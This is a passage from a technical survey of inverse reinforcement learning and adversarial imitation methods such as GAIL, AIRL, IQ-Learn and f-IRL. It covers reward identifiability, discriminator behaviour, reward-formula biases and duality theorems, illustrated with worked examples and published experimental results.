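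When a task has a deadline, demonstrations can sometimes identify the reward without a second environment. The expert's behaviour changes as the end approaches, because fewer later rewards remain to influence each choice. Cao and colleagues proved that if the reward itself stays the same over time, these changes can identify it up to a constant. With deterministic dynamics, for instance, this works if the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, and the task lasts at least d + 1 steps. The learner must know the expert's policy at each time step and any reward paid at the end.

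### Environments that are barely different

These theorems assume that the learner has access to each expert's exact policy. A finite set of demonstrations gives only an approximation, and a small error in it can cause a large error in the recovered reward if the environments are too similar.

Suppose the second two-path environment swaps the exits in only 1 percent of runs. Its expert then reveals

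r(L) − r(R) + 0.98 × (r(G) − r(D)) = 1.96.

Subtracting this from the first equation gives 0.02 × (r(G) − r(D)) = 0.04. If the right-hand sides were known exactly, this would determine r(G) − r(D) as firmly as the full swap did. But with 1,000 demonstrations from each expert, each right-hand side is typically off by about 0.1. Their difference is then off by about 0.14, and dividing by 0.02 gives an error of about 7 in r(G) − r(D). The learner could easily conclude that the dead end is better than the goal. With fully swapped exits, the same number of demonstrations would give r(G) − r(D) to within about 0.07.

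*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) contains a starker example. It has two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, and a true reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. The expert's actions have no effect, so it chooses them at random and would do the same if the reward were reversed. In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β.

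The rank condition holds for any β above zero, so exact knowledge of both policies would identify the reward. But when β is small, the negated reward fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. With β = 0.01, the second expert would pick the special action 49.8 percent of the time under the true reward and 50.2 percent under the negated one. The gap would reach twice the sampling error only after roughly 50,000 recorded choices in that state.

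The mistake changes the agent's behavior in a third environment, where an agent in state 1 can choose whether to stay. An agent trained on the true reward stays about 66 percent of the time, and one trained on the negated reward stays about 36 percent of the time.

To measure this risk, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles. In each environment, the reward changes that do not affect behaviour have the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)] and form a subspace, like a plane through the origin. The subspaces of two environments always share the constant rewards, so the first principal angle between them is zero. The second angle measures how close they come to sharing any other change. If it is zero, there is another change that neither expert reveals, and the rank condition fails. If it is small but not zero, there is a change that both experts barely reveal.

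When both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss from using that reward in any other environment is at most a constant times ε̂/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the second principal angle. For small angles, halving θ roughly quadruples the bound. The constant is enormous in the usual entropy-regularised setting. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and a temperature of 1, one of its factors is e²⁰, nearly half a billion. The bound shows how the risk depends on the angle, but it is too loose to help decide how many demonstrations to collect.

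Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also tested the idea on a windy grid, with one expert facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the second principal angle. As this angle grew, the recovered reward came closer to the true one and worked better under a south wind and in still air with the action labels rearranged.

With a single expert and an unrestricted reward, exact transfer cannot be guaranteed, even for arbitrarily small changes in the dynamics. Approximate transfer to similar environments is still possible. The bound on the loss depends on how well the reward fits the expert and on the largest principal angle between the training and test environments. Here a *small* angle helps, because behaviour in the test environment then depends less on parts of the reward that the training environment left undetermined.

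### Choosing among the rewards that fit

When demonstrations are the only data available, most popular algorithms return an arbitrary feasible reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that this gives no reason to expect good results and no estimate of how bad they might be. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the feasible rewards. That policy's worst-case loss, which they call the uninformativeness of the data for the task, indicates whether the demonstrations are good enough.

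For the swapped two-path problem, suppose that every state's reward lies between −2 and 2, and ignore the entropy bonus. Among the rewards that fit the original demonstrations, some make the left path 6 better than the right after the swap, and others make it 6 worse. Always taking the same path could therefore lose 6, while tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 3, so the cautious policy is the coin toss. Its uninformativeness of 3 indicates that the demonstrations give almost no information about the new task. If the exits had stayed where they were, copying the expert would have matched the expert's return under every feasible reward. Lazzati and Metelli note that many imitation learning algorithms can be understood as this cautious rule applied to imitation.

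The same principle can select a reward instead of a policy. It selects the centre of the feasible set, meaning the reward whose greatest distance from any member of the set is smallest. This reward may lie outside the set, just as the centre of a ring is not on the ring, and it would then not explain the demonstrations used to find it.

A less cautious approach, taken by Lazzati and Metelli (2025) in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, is to choose the policy with the smallest average loss over the feasible rewards. They show that planning with the average reward produces this policy. The average depends on which rewards are treated as equally plausible. A common choice, weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, favours some expert policies over others before any data are observed. They remove this bias by limiting the size of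 the values and advantages (the differences Q − V) that a reward implies.

With that choice, if the expert is soft-optimal and visits every state, the average reward is log π(a|s), up to a rescaling that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. This is because every v in the formula of Cao and colleagues is as plausible as −v, so the terms containing v cancel. If the expert is deterministic, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action in each state it visited and 0 for the alternatives. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies still largely repeated the expert's actions, which now led the opposite way.

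In the two-path example, this average is the last reward in the table, and it sends a new agent left to the dead end. Averaging over rewards that may depend on actions makes reward recovery similar to behavioural cloning. If only state rewards between −2 and 2 are allowed, and all those that fit the demonstrations are equally plausible, the average is instead +0.5 in L and G and −0.5 in R and D. This raises the true return from 0.24 to 1.00 without extra demonstrations.

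## How does adversarial imitation work, and what is left in the discriminator?

Adversarial imitation also trains its policy on a reward, but the reward comes from a discriminator that changes throughout training. If the learner ends up matching the expert exactly, the discriminator cannot tell them apart and gives every visited state-action pair the same score. This is the standard argument that a finished discriminator is not a reward function. The argument is sound for an exact match, but training may stop well before the learner reaches one, and an entropy bonus usually makes an exact match impossible.

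### One round of GAIL

GAIL starts with a randomly initialised policy and discriminator and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D rises on the expert's recordings and falls on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's state-action pairs the reward −log(1 − D), which is largest where the discriminator is most confident that it is seeing the expert.
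4. Adjust the policy slightly towards a higher return under that reward, plus an optional entropy bonus with weight λ.

Ho and Ermon label the classes the opposite way. Their D is the probability that a sample came from the learner, and their policy minimises the cost log D. With the labels swapped, that cost becomes log(1 − D), and reversing its sign gives the reward in step 3.

GAIL uses the discriminator's output as an ordinary reward and trains the policy with reinforcement learning. An image generator can improve by following the discriminator's gradient back through the generated picture, but GAIL cannot do this because the environment's unknown dynamics lie between the policy's actions and the states that follow.

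### The best discriminator

For a fixed learner, step 2 maximises the sum over all state-action pairs of

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D),

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures. If D can take any value at each pair, each term has its own maximum. Its derivative, ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), is zero when

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

The log-odds are then log(ρ_E/ρ_π). They measure how much more often the expert visits a pair than the learner does, which need not correspond to how valuable the pair is.

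If both occupancy measures are scaled to add up to 1, substituting the best D into the sum gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus 2 log 2. Ho and Ermon define this divergence as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two occupancy measures from their average. It is zero only when the two measures are identical, so without an entropy bonus the policy that minimises it is the expert's. Ho and Ermon derived this objective from inverse reinforcement learning through a duality theorem.

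Suppose the two-path learner starts by going left half the time. On the left path, the best discriminator gives D = 0.881/(0.881 + 0.5) = 0.638, with log-odds of 0.57. On the right path, it gives D = 0.119/(0.119 + 0.5) = 0.193, with log-odds of −1.43. The reward is 1.02 per step on the left and 0.21 on the right, so the policy shifts left.

The shift has to be small, because a learner that fully maximised this reward would always go left. The next discriminator would give 0.47 to the left path and 1 to the right, and the learner would swing back. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can change the action probabilities. The reason they gave was noise in the gradient, but the limit also damps these swings.

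### The case for a flat discriminator

Once the learner goes left with probability 0.881, D is 0.5 on both paths and the log-odds are zero. The learner then receives a reward of 0.69 at every step, or 2.08 over three steps, on either path, so the discriminator no longer contains any information about the expert's preference.

Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* why, in an ordinary generative adversarial network, the generator can stably match the data only if the discriminator rates all samples equally. If the discriminator still rated some samples above others, the generator would start producing more of the highly rated ones. It would then stop matching the data, because the discriminator's ratings are its only training signal.

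D equals 0.5 only on pairs that the expert and learner visit. For pairs that neither visits, the formula for D is 0/0 and the training loss does not constrain D. A neural network still outputs a number for these pairs, but it depends on the network's architecture and training history. These unvisited pairs may become important when the dynamics change.

### What an entropy bonus leaves behind

Training settles at a saddle point, where neither the policy nor the discriminator can improve while the other stays fixed. If the entropy weight λ is positive, the policy at that point maximises the return from −log(1 − D) plus λ times its entropy, so it is soft-optimal for that reward at temperature λ.

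An exact match no longer satisfies this condition. If D were 0.5 everywhere, both paths would earn the same reward and the entropy bonus would pull the two-path learner towards going left half the time. The learner instead settles between that and the expert's behaviour, and the discriminator can still detect the remaining difference. Solving the two conditions together gives these saddle points:

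| Entropy weight λ | Learner goes left | D, left path | D, right path | Left path's advantage in return | Advantage divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | – |
| 0.001 | 88.1% | 0.5000 | 0.4997 | 0.002 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 86.7% | 0.504 | 0.472 | 0.19 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 75.5% | 0.538 | 0.328 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The true advantage of the left path is 2. A large λ leaves a clear signal, but the learner it comes from is more random than the expert. When λ is small, dividing the signal by λ gives nearly the right answer, but the signal is too small to measure. With 1,000 runs from each side, sampling error alone would shift D on the right path by about 0.03, a hundred times the gap in the second row.

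Even a perfectly measured signal would be only one of many rewards that fit the behaviour. It splits the credit equally among the left turn, L and G, so an agent trained on it after the exits swap would still go left more often than right.

This exception barely applies to the original experiments, because Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher, a simulated arm, where they also tried 0.001 and 0.01.

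Zhou and colleagues' algorithm replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The two are equivalent when the reference policy chooses actions uniformly at random. They note that the reference could instead be a cloned policy. If the clone matched the expert, the penalty would no longer pull the learner away from the expert's behavior, and an exact match with a flat reward would again be stable.

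### Giving up the classifier

Dai and colleagues found that a discriminator can keep its information when the generated and real distributions match exactly, provided it is not a classifier. Their discriminator assigns each sample an unbounded cost and is trained to widen the gap between the average cost of generated samples and that of real ones. The generator minimises the average cost of its samples plus a term K that depends on its own distribution.

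When the generator's distribution matches the data's, the gap between their average costs is zero for any cost function, so K determines the costs. If K is the negative entropy, the cost of each sample x in the data must equal −log p(x) plus a constant, where p(x) is the sample's probability. The discriminator then ranks these samples correctly by probability, even though the generator reproduces the data. If K is constant, every sample in the data has the same cost.

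Adding the same K to an ordinary adversarial network doesn't have this effect, because the best classifier still depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. It therefore retains information only while the distributions differ, as in the table above.

Dai and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional synthetic data. In one test, an ordinary network's generator came within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.04 of the true distribution, but the distribution implied by its discriminator was 6.49 away. With an entropy term and the new objective, these divergences were 0.03 and 0.52. An ordinary discriminator's last hidden layer can still hold useful information even when its output is uninformative. On handwritten digits, a simple classifier using that layer had an error rate of 1.3 percent, compared with 3.4 percent with a randomly initialised network.

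These results concern samples generated in one go. In a sequential task, the reward would still be ambiguous.

### Discriminators from real training runs

A discriminator can also be nearly flat when the learner is a poor imitator. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulation of Klask, a table game in which players use magnetic pegs to hit a ball into a goal. The learner mostly drifted passively to the centre, yet the discriminator's accuracy was only 55 to 60 percent, close to guessing.

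They then varied the distance between peg and ball and held everything else fixed. D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, but it fell with every increase in distance. They suggest using such probes to find useful terms for a hand-written reward. The evidence is limited to one variable in one discriminator. It is also unclear why the learner failed to use the signal. The learner moved at full speed, five times the expert's limit, on 99.65 percent of steps, so the discriminator may have relied on speed instead of distance.

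The reverse can happen when training uses a replay buffer, a store of the learner's past experience. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies tried so far. Suppose half of the two-path buffer came from the uniform learner and half from one that matches the expert. The best D would be 0.56 on the left and 0.28 on the right, partly reflecting the learner's past mistakes even though its current policy is already correct.

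Albaba, Christen and colleagues (*RILe*, 2024) measured the correlation between changes in GAIL's reward and changes in performance as a simulated robot learned to walk. It was positive at first, then turned negative and stayed negative. They suspect that the discriminator saturates, meaning its outputs stop responding to small improvements, but they did not test this explanation separately. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies that act on images and instructions, also warns that discriminator accuracy and task success can diverge.

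### Turning the log-odds into a reward

GAIL's −log(1 − D) is one of several reward formulas in use. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares four and adds a fifth, DAIL, found by automated search. All five depend only on the log-odds, ℓ. The table gives the reward per step in the two-path example for the uniform learner and at an exact match.

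| Formula | Left path | Right path | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL: −log(1 − D) | 1.02 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| AIRL: ℓ | 0.57 | −1.43 | 0 |
| log D | −0.45 | −1.65 | −0.69 |
| FAIRL: −ℓ exp(ℓ) | −1.00 | 0.34 | 0 |
| DAIL: ½ D (tanh ℓ + 1) | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

FAIRL's formula penalises pairs that the expert visits much more often than the learner does, so here it would wrongly push the learner away from the left path, which the other formulas all favour. But runs in the two-path example always have the same length. When run lengths vary, the sign of the reward also matters.

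GAIL's theory assumes that runs never end. Every policy then has the same total occupancy, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't change how policies rank. In practice many runs end, and implementations usually give zero reward after that. A reward that is always positive, such as −log(1 − D), therefore encourages the learner to prolong the run, while one that is always negative, such as log D, encourages it to end the run early.

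Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with an expert that moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, and a learner that returns once from state 2 to state 1 before finishing. The discriminator trained to tell them apart assigns 0.5 to the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 to the move to the goal and 0 to the step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, GAIL's reward formula then gives the detour a return of 2.44 and the expert's direct route a return of 1.78.

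A log-odds reward can be positive or negative, but it can still be biased. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so most rewards are negative and the learner may end runs early to avoid them.

To remove the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when a run ends and never leaves. They include this state in both sets of recordings, and the discriminator learns a reward for it, so the time at which a run ends becomes part of the behaviour to imitate.

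Their experiments show how strong the bias can be. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that gets more reward by staying upright, they fixed D at 0.5 instead of training it. The learner still reached about a third of the expert's return and outperformed behavioural cloning. With a robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, GAIL's formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but the method with an absorbing state learned the task. A good score on a survival task is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned what the expert wants.

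### Experiments from 2016 to 2021

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs. GAIL's advantage over cloning was largest when demonstrations were few. With four trajectories on HalfCheetah, a running task, GAIL scored 4,516 and the expert 4,463, while cloning scored −494, below a random policy's −282. Reacher was the exception, where cloning scored −11 with four trajectories and GAIL scored −67, below the random policy's −43. Adding an entropy bonus with weight 0.001 raised GAIL's score to −32, even though the bonus rules out an exact match.

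GAIL needed 25 million environment steps on Hopper and 75 million on the humanoid. Kostrikov and colleagues reused old experience, which cut the number of steps by a factor of ten on average.

In the largest comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks and varied over 50 design choices. Where run lengths varied and there was no absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas. Its advantage disappeared once they added the absorbing state, which supports the explanation that much of the advantage came from the bias. FAIRL did much worse than the other formulas in their first sweep, probably because its exponential term can become very large.

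With the absorbing state in place, the log-odds formula worked best on demonstrations from a trained agent, and −log(1 − D) worked best on demonstrations from people. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because people are harder to match. The human demonstrators could stop when they had finished, whereas the learner's runs always lasted 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. The log-odds formula corresponds to a divergence that sets no limit on the penalty for behaviour the expert never shows, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded. The study included human demonstrations for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

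Details that have little to do with the adversarial idea also mattered. Rescaling the observations often changed performance more than changing the formula did. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard remedies for overfitting, worked about as well as regularisers designed for adversarial training. The four easiest tasks needed hardly any regularisation.

Starting from a cloned policy helped little, because updates based on an untrained discriminator and value estimate quickly degraded it. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) pretrains both the policy and the reward, and proves that any potential-shaped version of the true reward is enough for this pretraining.

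### Newer formulas and discriminators

To find DAIL, Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose 200 reward formulas over three hours. They trained a policy with each on a small version of the game *Space Invaders* and kept the formulas whose policies behaved most like the expert. In that game, DAIL's return was 12.5 percent higher than GAIL's. It also had a higher average score on other games and on simulated robots, although AIRL's formula had a slightly higher median on the robots.

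They attribute the gain to how DAIL treats poor behaviour. At log-odds of −2, typical of a near-random policy, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.13 per step and DAIL's gives 0.002. But DAIL's advantage depends on how the discriminator is regularised, and it beat GAIL with only three of five methods. DAIL's reward function also corresponds to no known divergence, so it has no theoretical guarantee. Because the reward is always positive, DAIL may still benefit from the survival bias in games where run lengths vary.

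*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* replaces the usual discriminator with one based on flow matching, which trains a model to turn random noise into realistic data. The model's error on a sample indicates how much the sample differs from the training data. The discriminator measures this error under an "expert" label and a "learner" label, and divides the difference by 0.1 to get the log-odds. The same model also generates actions for the learner to copy. On a walking task with demonstrations that scored 5,357, the method scored 4,287, about twice the cloning methods' scores. With demonstrations that scored only 265, it scored 99, against 247 for the best cloning method, because the reward had become almost uninformative.

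RILe, the method of Albaba and colleagues, adds a second learning agent, the trainer, which sets the reward. The trainer's own reward at each step is highest when it sets a reward close to 2D − 1, but it also learns from the longer-term effects of its choices. On a humanoid walking task where the expert scores 1,000, RILe scored 831 and GAIL 181. Giving GAIL a stronger discriminator, based on an image-generation technique called diffusion, raised its score to 815, so most of that gain may not require the extra agent. With the diffusion-based discriminator, RILe's score fell to 528.

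Some variants change the discriminator's input or give it an additional function. In *ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, the discriminator evaluates short windows of motion, which can reveal patterns that a single step cannot. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) builds the discriminator around a barrier function, a score intended to be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Training raises the score in states from the expert's recordings and lowers it in states from the learner's stored experience. Once the learner visits the same states as the expert, training both raises and lowers the score in those states, so the safety score has much the same problem as GAIL's reward.

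## In what sense are the two the same problem?

Two theorems from 2016 show that the families are closely related. Ho and Ermon proved that recovering a cost and then training a policy on it amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure. Finn and colleagues proved that training a discriminator of a particular form is the same computation as guided cost learning. These theorems establish equivalences between policies and between training procedures, but they don't determine which reward a method ends up with. Some later methods both match distributions and return a reward.

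### A reward as a price

Duality is a way of replacing a constraint with a reward or penalty. Suppose the learner in the two-path example must act as randomly as possible while matching the expert's occupancy measure. Without the matching constraint, it would go left half the time. An engineer could impose the constraint directly by making the learner go left in 88.1 percent of runs. Alternatively, the engineer could give it a reward w for every run that goes left and have it maximise expected reward plus entropy. With a reward of 1, it would go left in 73.1 percent of runs, and with a reward of 3, in 95.3 percent. A reward of 2, which is the true reward, gives the expert's 88.1 percent.

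Mathematicians call the constrained problem the primal and the search for the right reward the dual. The dual maximizes the expert's expected reward minus the highest total of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve. With two paths and a reward of w on one of them, this difference is 0.881w − log(eʷ + 1). It equals −0.43 when w is 1, −0.37 when w is 2 and −0.41 when w is 3, and it peaks at 2. The peak value equals the best value in the primal, which is the negative of the expert's entropy. The same expression is the average log-probability of the demonstrations, so solving the dual here is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

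Ho and Ermon showed that, in general, the recovered cost solves the dual problem and the policy trained on that cost solves the primal. They interpret the classic algorithms as dual ascent, which repeatedly fixes the costs, solves a whole reinforcement learning problem to find the policy's response, and then adjusts the costs. Adversarial imitation searches for the primal solution, the policy, without fully solving a reinforcement learning problem each time.

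### The duality theorem

If a cost can take any value for every state and action, it can easily overfit a finite set of demonstrations. Ho and Ermon therefore subtract a penalty ψ(c) from the dual objective. They proved that, for any well-behaved convex penalty, recovering a cost and then training a policy on it gives the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, and ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) is the maximum over all costs c of

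(learner's expected cost) − (expert's expected cost) − ψ(c).

In words, ψ* is the widest gap that any cost function can open between the learner and the expert, after paying the penalty.

The proof uses a saddle point. The full objective is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, so minimising over policies and maximising over costs can happen in either order. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the cost at the saddle point. Reinforcement learning on that cost then finds the saddle point's policy, because the entropy term makes the optimal policy unique.

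Different penalties give different imitation methods:

| Penalty on the cost | What the policy minimises, apart from the entropy term |
|---|---|
| Constant | Nothing else: it must match the occupancy measure exactly |
| Zero for weighted sums of known features with a weight vector no longer than 1, infinite for other costs | The distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations |
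| The average of −c − log(1 − eᶜ) over the expert's data, with c always negative | The Jensen–Shannon divergence, as in GAIL |

Substituting c = log(1 − D) introduces GAIL's discriminator, D. The −c in the penalty cancels the expert's expected cost, leaving the learner's average of log(1 − D) plus the expert's average of log D. GAIL trains its discriminator on this objective.

Exact matching would prevent the learner from visiting any state-action pair missing from the recordings, and in a large environment many are missing. Feature matching avoids this, but it can fail when no weighted sum of the features explains the expert's behavior. In Ho and Ermon's experiments with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, feature matching produced policies worse than random actions. GAIL's penalty allows a much wider range of cost functions and adapts to the expert's data.

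The penalty also changes the recovered reward and the learner's behaviour. With an entropy weight of 1, unpenalised reward recovery gives the left path an advantage of 2, and the learner goes left in 88.1 percent of runs. With GAIL's penalty, the advantage is 1.13 and the learner goes left in 75.5 percent of runs, as calculated in the previous section. GAIL is therefore equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning with GAIL's own penalty, a version that most people don't use to recover rewards.

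The equivalence weakens further without an entropy bonus. When GAIL matches the expert exactly, its cost is flat, so every policy is optimal and a new policy trained on that cost may not reproduce the expert. Ho and Ermon's proof relies on entropy to rule this out, but most of their GAIL experiments had no entropy bonus.

### Writing the policy into the discriminator

Finn and colleagues started from the discriminator. For whole paths, the best one outputs p/(p + q), where p is the probability that the expert takes the path and q the probability that the learner does. An ordinary discriminator has to learn this entire ratio from samples. But the learner's own policy is known, so q can be calculated. Finn and colleagues wrote q into the discriminator and left only p to be learned, in the form that maximum entropy assumes:

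D(path) = [exp(return)/Z] / [exp(return)/Z + q(path)].

The log-odds are then the return minus log Z minus log q. If Z is a trainable number, three facts follow:

1. **The best Z is an importance-sampling estimate.** Setting the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to Z to zero gives Z as the average of exp(return)/m over an equal mixture of expert and learner paths. Here m is the average of exp(return)/Z and q, and it estimates how likely each path is in the mixture. Guided cost learning estimates Z with the same formula.
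2. **The reward receives the same update.** With that Z, the discriminator's loss and guided cost learning's loss have the same gradient with respect to the reward's parameters. Both raise the return of the expert's paths and lower that of the mixture's paths, weighted by [exp(return)/Z]/m.
3. **The policy has the same objective.** If the learner minimises log(1 − D) − log D, substituting the formula for D gives log q + log Z − return. Since log Z is fixed while the policy trains, the learner maximises expected return plus entropy, exactly as guided cost learning's sampler does.

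The equality holds for guided cost learning's approximation, not for exact maximum likelihood. Computing its weights requires the expert's probability for each path, which is unknown, so the algorithm uses the current model's estimate instead. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) argues that such weights may be biased.

The two-path example confirms this. Suppose all the reward weights are still zero, so the true Z is 2, and the learner goes left in 20 percent of runs. Even with unlimited samples, the discriminator's best Z is 2.66, and the update for L is 0.175 instead of the exact maximum entropy gradient of 0.381. Both errors disappear once the model fits the demonstrations, because the substituted probabilities are then correct.

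Building q into the discriminator also means that it still contains the return after training. When the learner matches the expert, the log-odds are zero on both paths, just as in GAIL, but the return stored inside the discriminator still differs between them. After subtracting log Z, it is log 0.881 = −0.13 on the left path and log 0.119 = −2.13 on the right, which gives the correct difference of 2. GAIL's discriminator has no separate place for the return. Finn and colleagues write that its cost stays implicit and cannot be recovered, so users discard the discriminator and keep the policy. AIRL applies their construction to single steps instead of whole paths.

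### Equal policies, different rewards

The theorems guarantee a unique policy but not a unique reward, because some of the constraints are redundant. To match the expert in the two-path example, the learner must visit S, L, R, G and D with the right frequencies, but once the frequency of left turns is right, the dynamics determine the others. An engineer can therefore move the reward of 2 from the left turn to L or to G without changing what the learner does.

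The same thing happens in any environment. Visits to a state must equal the runs that start there plus the discounted transitions into it, which gives one balance equation per state. As a result, adding v(s) − γE[v(s′)] to the reward, for any function v, changes the learner's and the expert's expected returns by the same amount, which leaves the dual objective unchanged. The rewards in Cao and colleagues' feasible set differ by these changes. A penalty like GAIL's singles out one cost, but Ho and Ermon chose it to make matching practical, and it contains no information about which of the equivalent rewards the expert has.

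*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that two policies with the same occupancy measure must agree in every state they visit but can differ in other states, so even the equality of policies is limited. This difference matters mainly for experts that always take the same action in a given state, because a soft-optimal expert tries every action sometimes. It matters more with several agents, since an opponent can steer play into states that no demonstration covers.

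The learner may also be unable to match the expert exactly. Suppose an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but the learner's steering must follow a single bell curve. Fitting the curve by maximum likelihood centres it on the obstacle. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) explains that minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises behaviour the expert never shows, tends to pick one side instead. Finn and colleagues expect a policy trained on a recovered cost to do the same, provided the cost is more flexible than the policy, so the choice of divergence matters more here than the choice between the two families of methods.

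Arenz and Neumann also identify how an adversarial reward differs from a solution to the inverse problem. The log-odds compare the expert with the current learner, so they become outdated as soon as the learner changes, and GAIL therefore has to update its policy in small steps. Arenz and Neumann add two terms to the log-odds, the log-probability of the old policy's actions and an entropy bonus. Over a whole run in the two-path example, the old policy cancels out, leaving the log-probability that the expert takes the path. A learner that fully optimises this reward goes left in 88.1 percent of runs. Arenz and Neumann proved that, with an accurate discriminator, any update that improves their objective, however large, also moves the policy closer to the expert.

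Anyone could make the same correction to a trained GAIL discriminator. When the policy matches the expert exactly, the discriminator's log-odds are zero, so the corrected reward is log π. This reward fits the demonstrations, but a new agent trained on it still goes to the dead end after the exits are swapped.

### IQ-Learn: one function instead of two

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, solve the same saddle-point problem without a discriminator. They learn only the function Q from maximum causal entropy, which gives the value of each action and thereby fixes V and the soft-optimal policy. Q also determines a reward, because rearranging the equation for Q gives

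r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

Each Q therefore corresponds to one policy and one reward. Training raises the implied reward on the expert's actions and lowers the value of the starting state, subject to a penalty on the reward. Garg and colleagues proved that this objective is concave in Q, and that a strongly convex penalty gives a unique solution. As in Ho and Ermon's theorem, the penalty determines how the distance between the learner and the expert is measured. Penalizing the squared reward gives the χ² divergence, and limiting the reward's range gives the total variation distance. When actions are continuous, V is hard to compute exactly, so the method trains a separate policy to approximate the one Q implies.

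In the two-path example, with a penalty of r²/4 per step, the left path has an advantage of 1.74 and the learner goes left in 85.0 percent of runs. The recovered reward is 0.07 for each step on the left path and −0.51 for each step on the right. A new agent trained on this reward after the exits swap would go right in only 36 percent of runs, for a true return of 0.72. The recovered reward explains the behaviour fairly well, but the penalty has spread the credit across all the steps.

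IQ-Learn imitates well from little data. With one demonstration on the simulated humanoid, it scored 5,227, against 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On Hopper, its recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later work found that IQ-Learn and GAIL leave Q undetermined outside the states and actions the expert visits.

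### f-IRL: a discriminator that only measures

Ni and colleagues wanted a stationary reward, meaning one that stays fixed and leads a new policy trained on it from scratch to match the expert. Their method, f-IRL, makes the learner's state distribution match the expert's, but the quantity it adjusts is the reward:

1. Train a policy to be soft-optimal for the current reward.
2. Train a discriminator on states from the expert and from this policy, and use D/(1 − D) to estimate how much more often the expert visits each state.
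3. Use these ratios to calculate how changing the reward would change the divergence between the two state distributions, and adjust the reward to reduce it.

The central result is an exact formula for the gradient in step 3. For the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, the resulting update raises the reward of states that tend to occur on paths where the ratios are high. The discriminator is used to estimate these ratios. The reward is stored in a separate network, so it remains even though the discriminator can end up giving every state the same output.

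In the two-path example, this version of f-IRL makes exactly the same updates as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so if it starts from zero, it also ends with +0.5 on L and G and −0.5 on R and D.

The result also exposes a gap in Ni and colleagues' claim that f-IRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant, and that this reward then works under any dynamics. Their argument builds on the theorem behind AIRL, and that theorem requires the expert's choices to link the states. The choices don't link them in the two-path example, and the f-IRL reward leaves an agent indifferent between the paths after the swap.

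Ni and colleagues tested whether their rewards were stationary by training new policies on them from scratch. Policies trained on rewards learned from a single demonstration earned 82 to 102 percent of the expert's return on four simulated robots. Those trained on rewards from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning did about as well, earning 79 to 96 percent. Ni and colleagues then disabled and shrank two of the Ant robot's legs. The original GAIL policy scored −30 on the altered robot, while a policy newly trained on the f-IRL reward scored 141. A policy trained on the maximum entropy reward scored 146, and one trained on the true reward scored 316. The recovered rewards were therefore much more useful than the GAIL policy, but policies trained on them earned less than half the score of the policy trained on the true reward.

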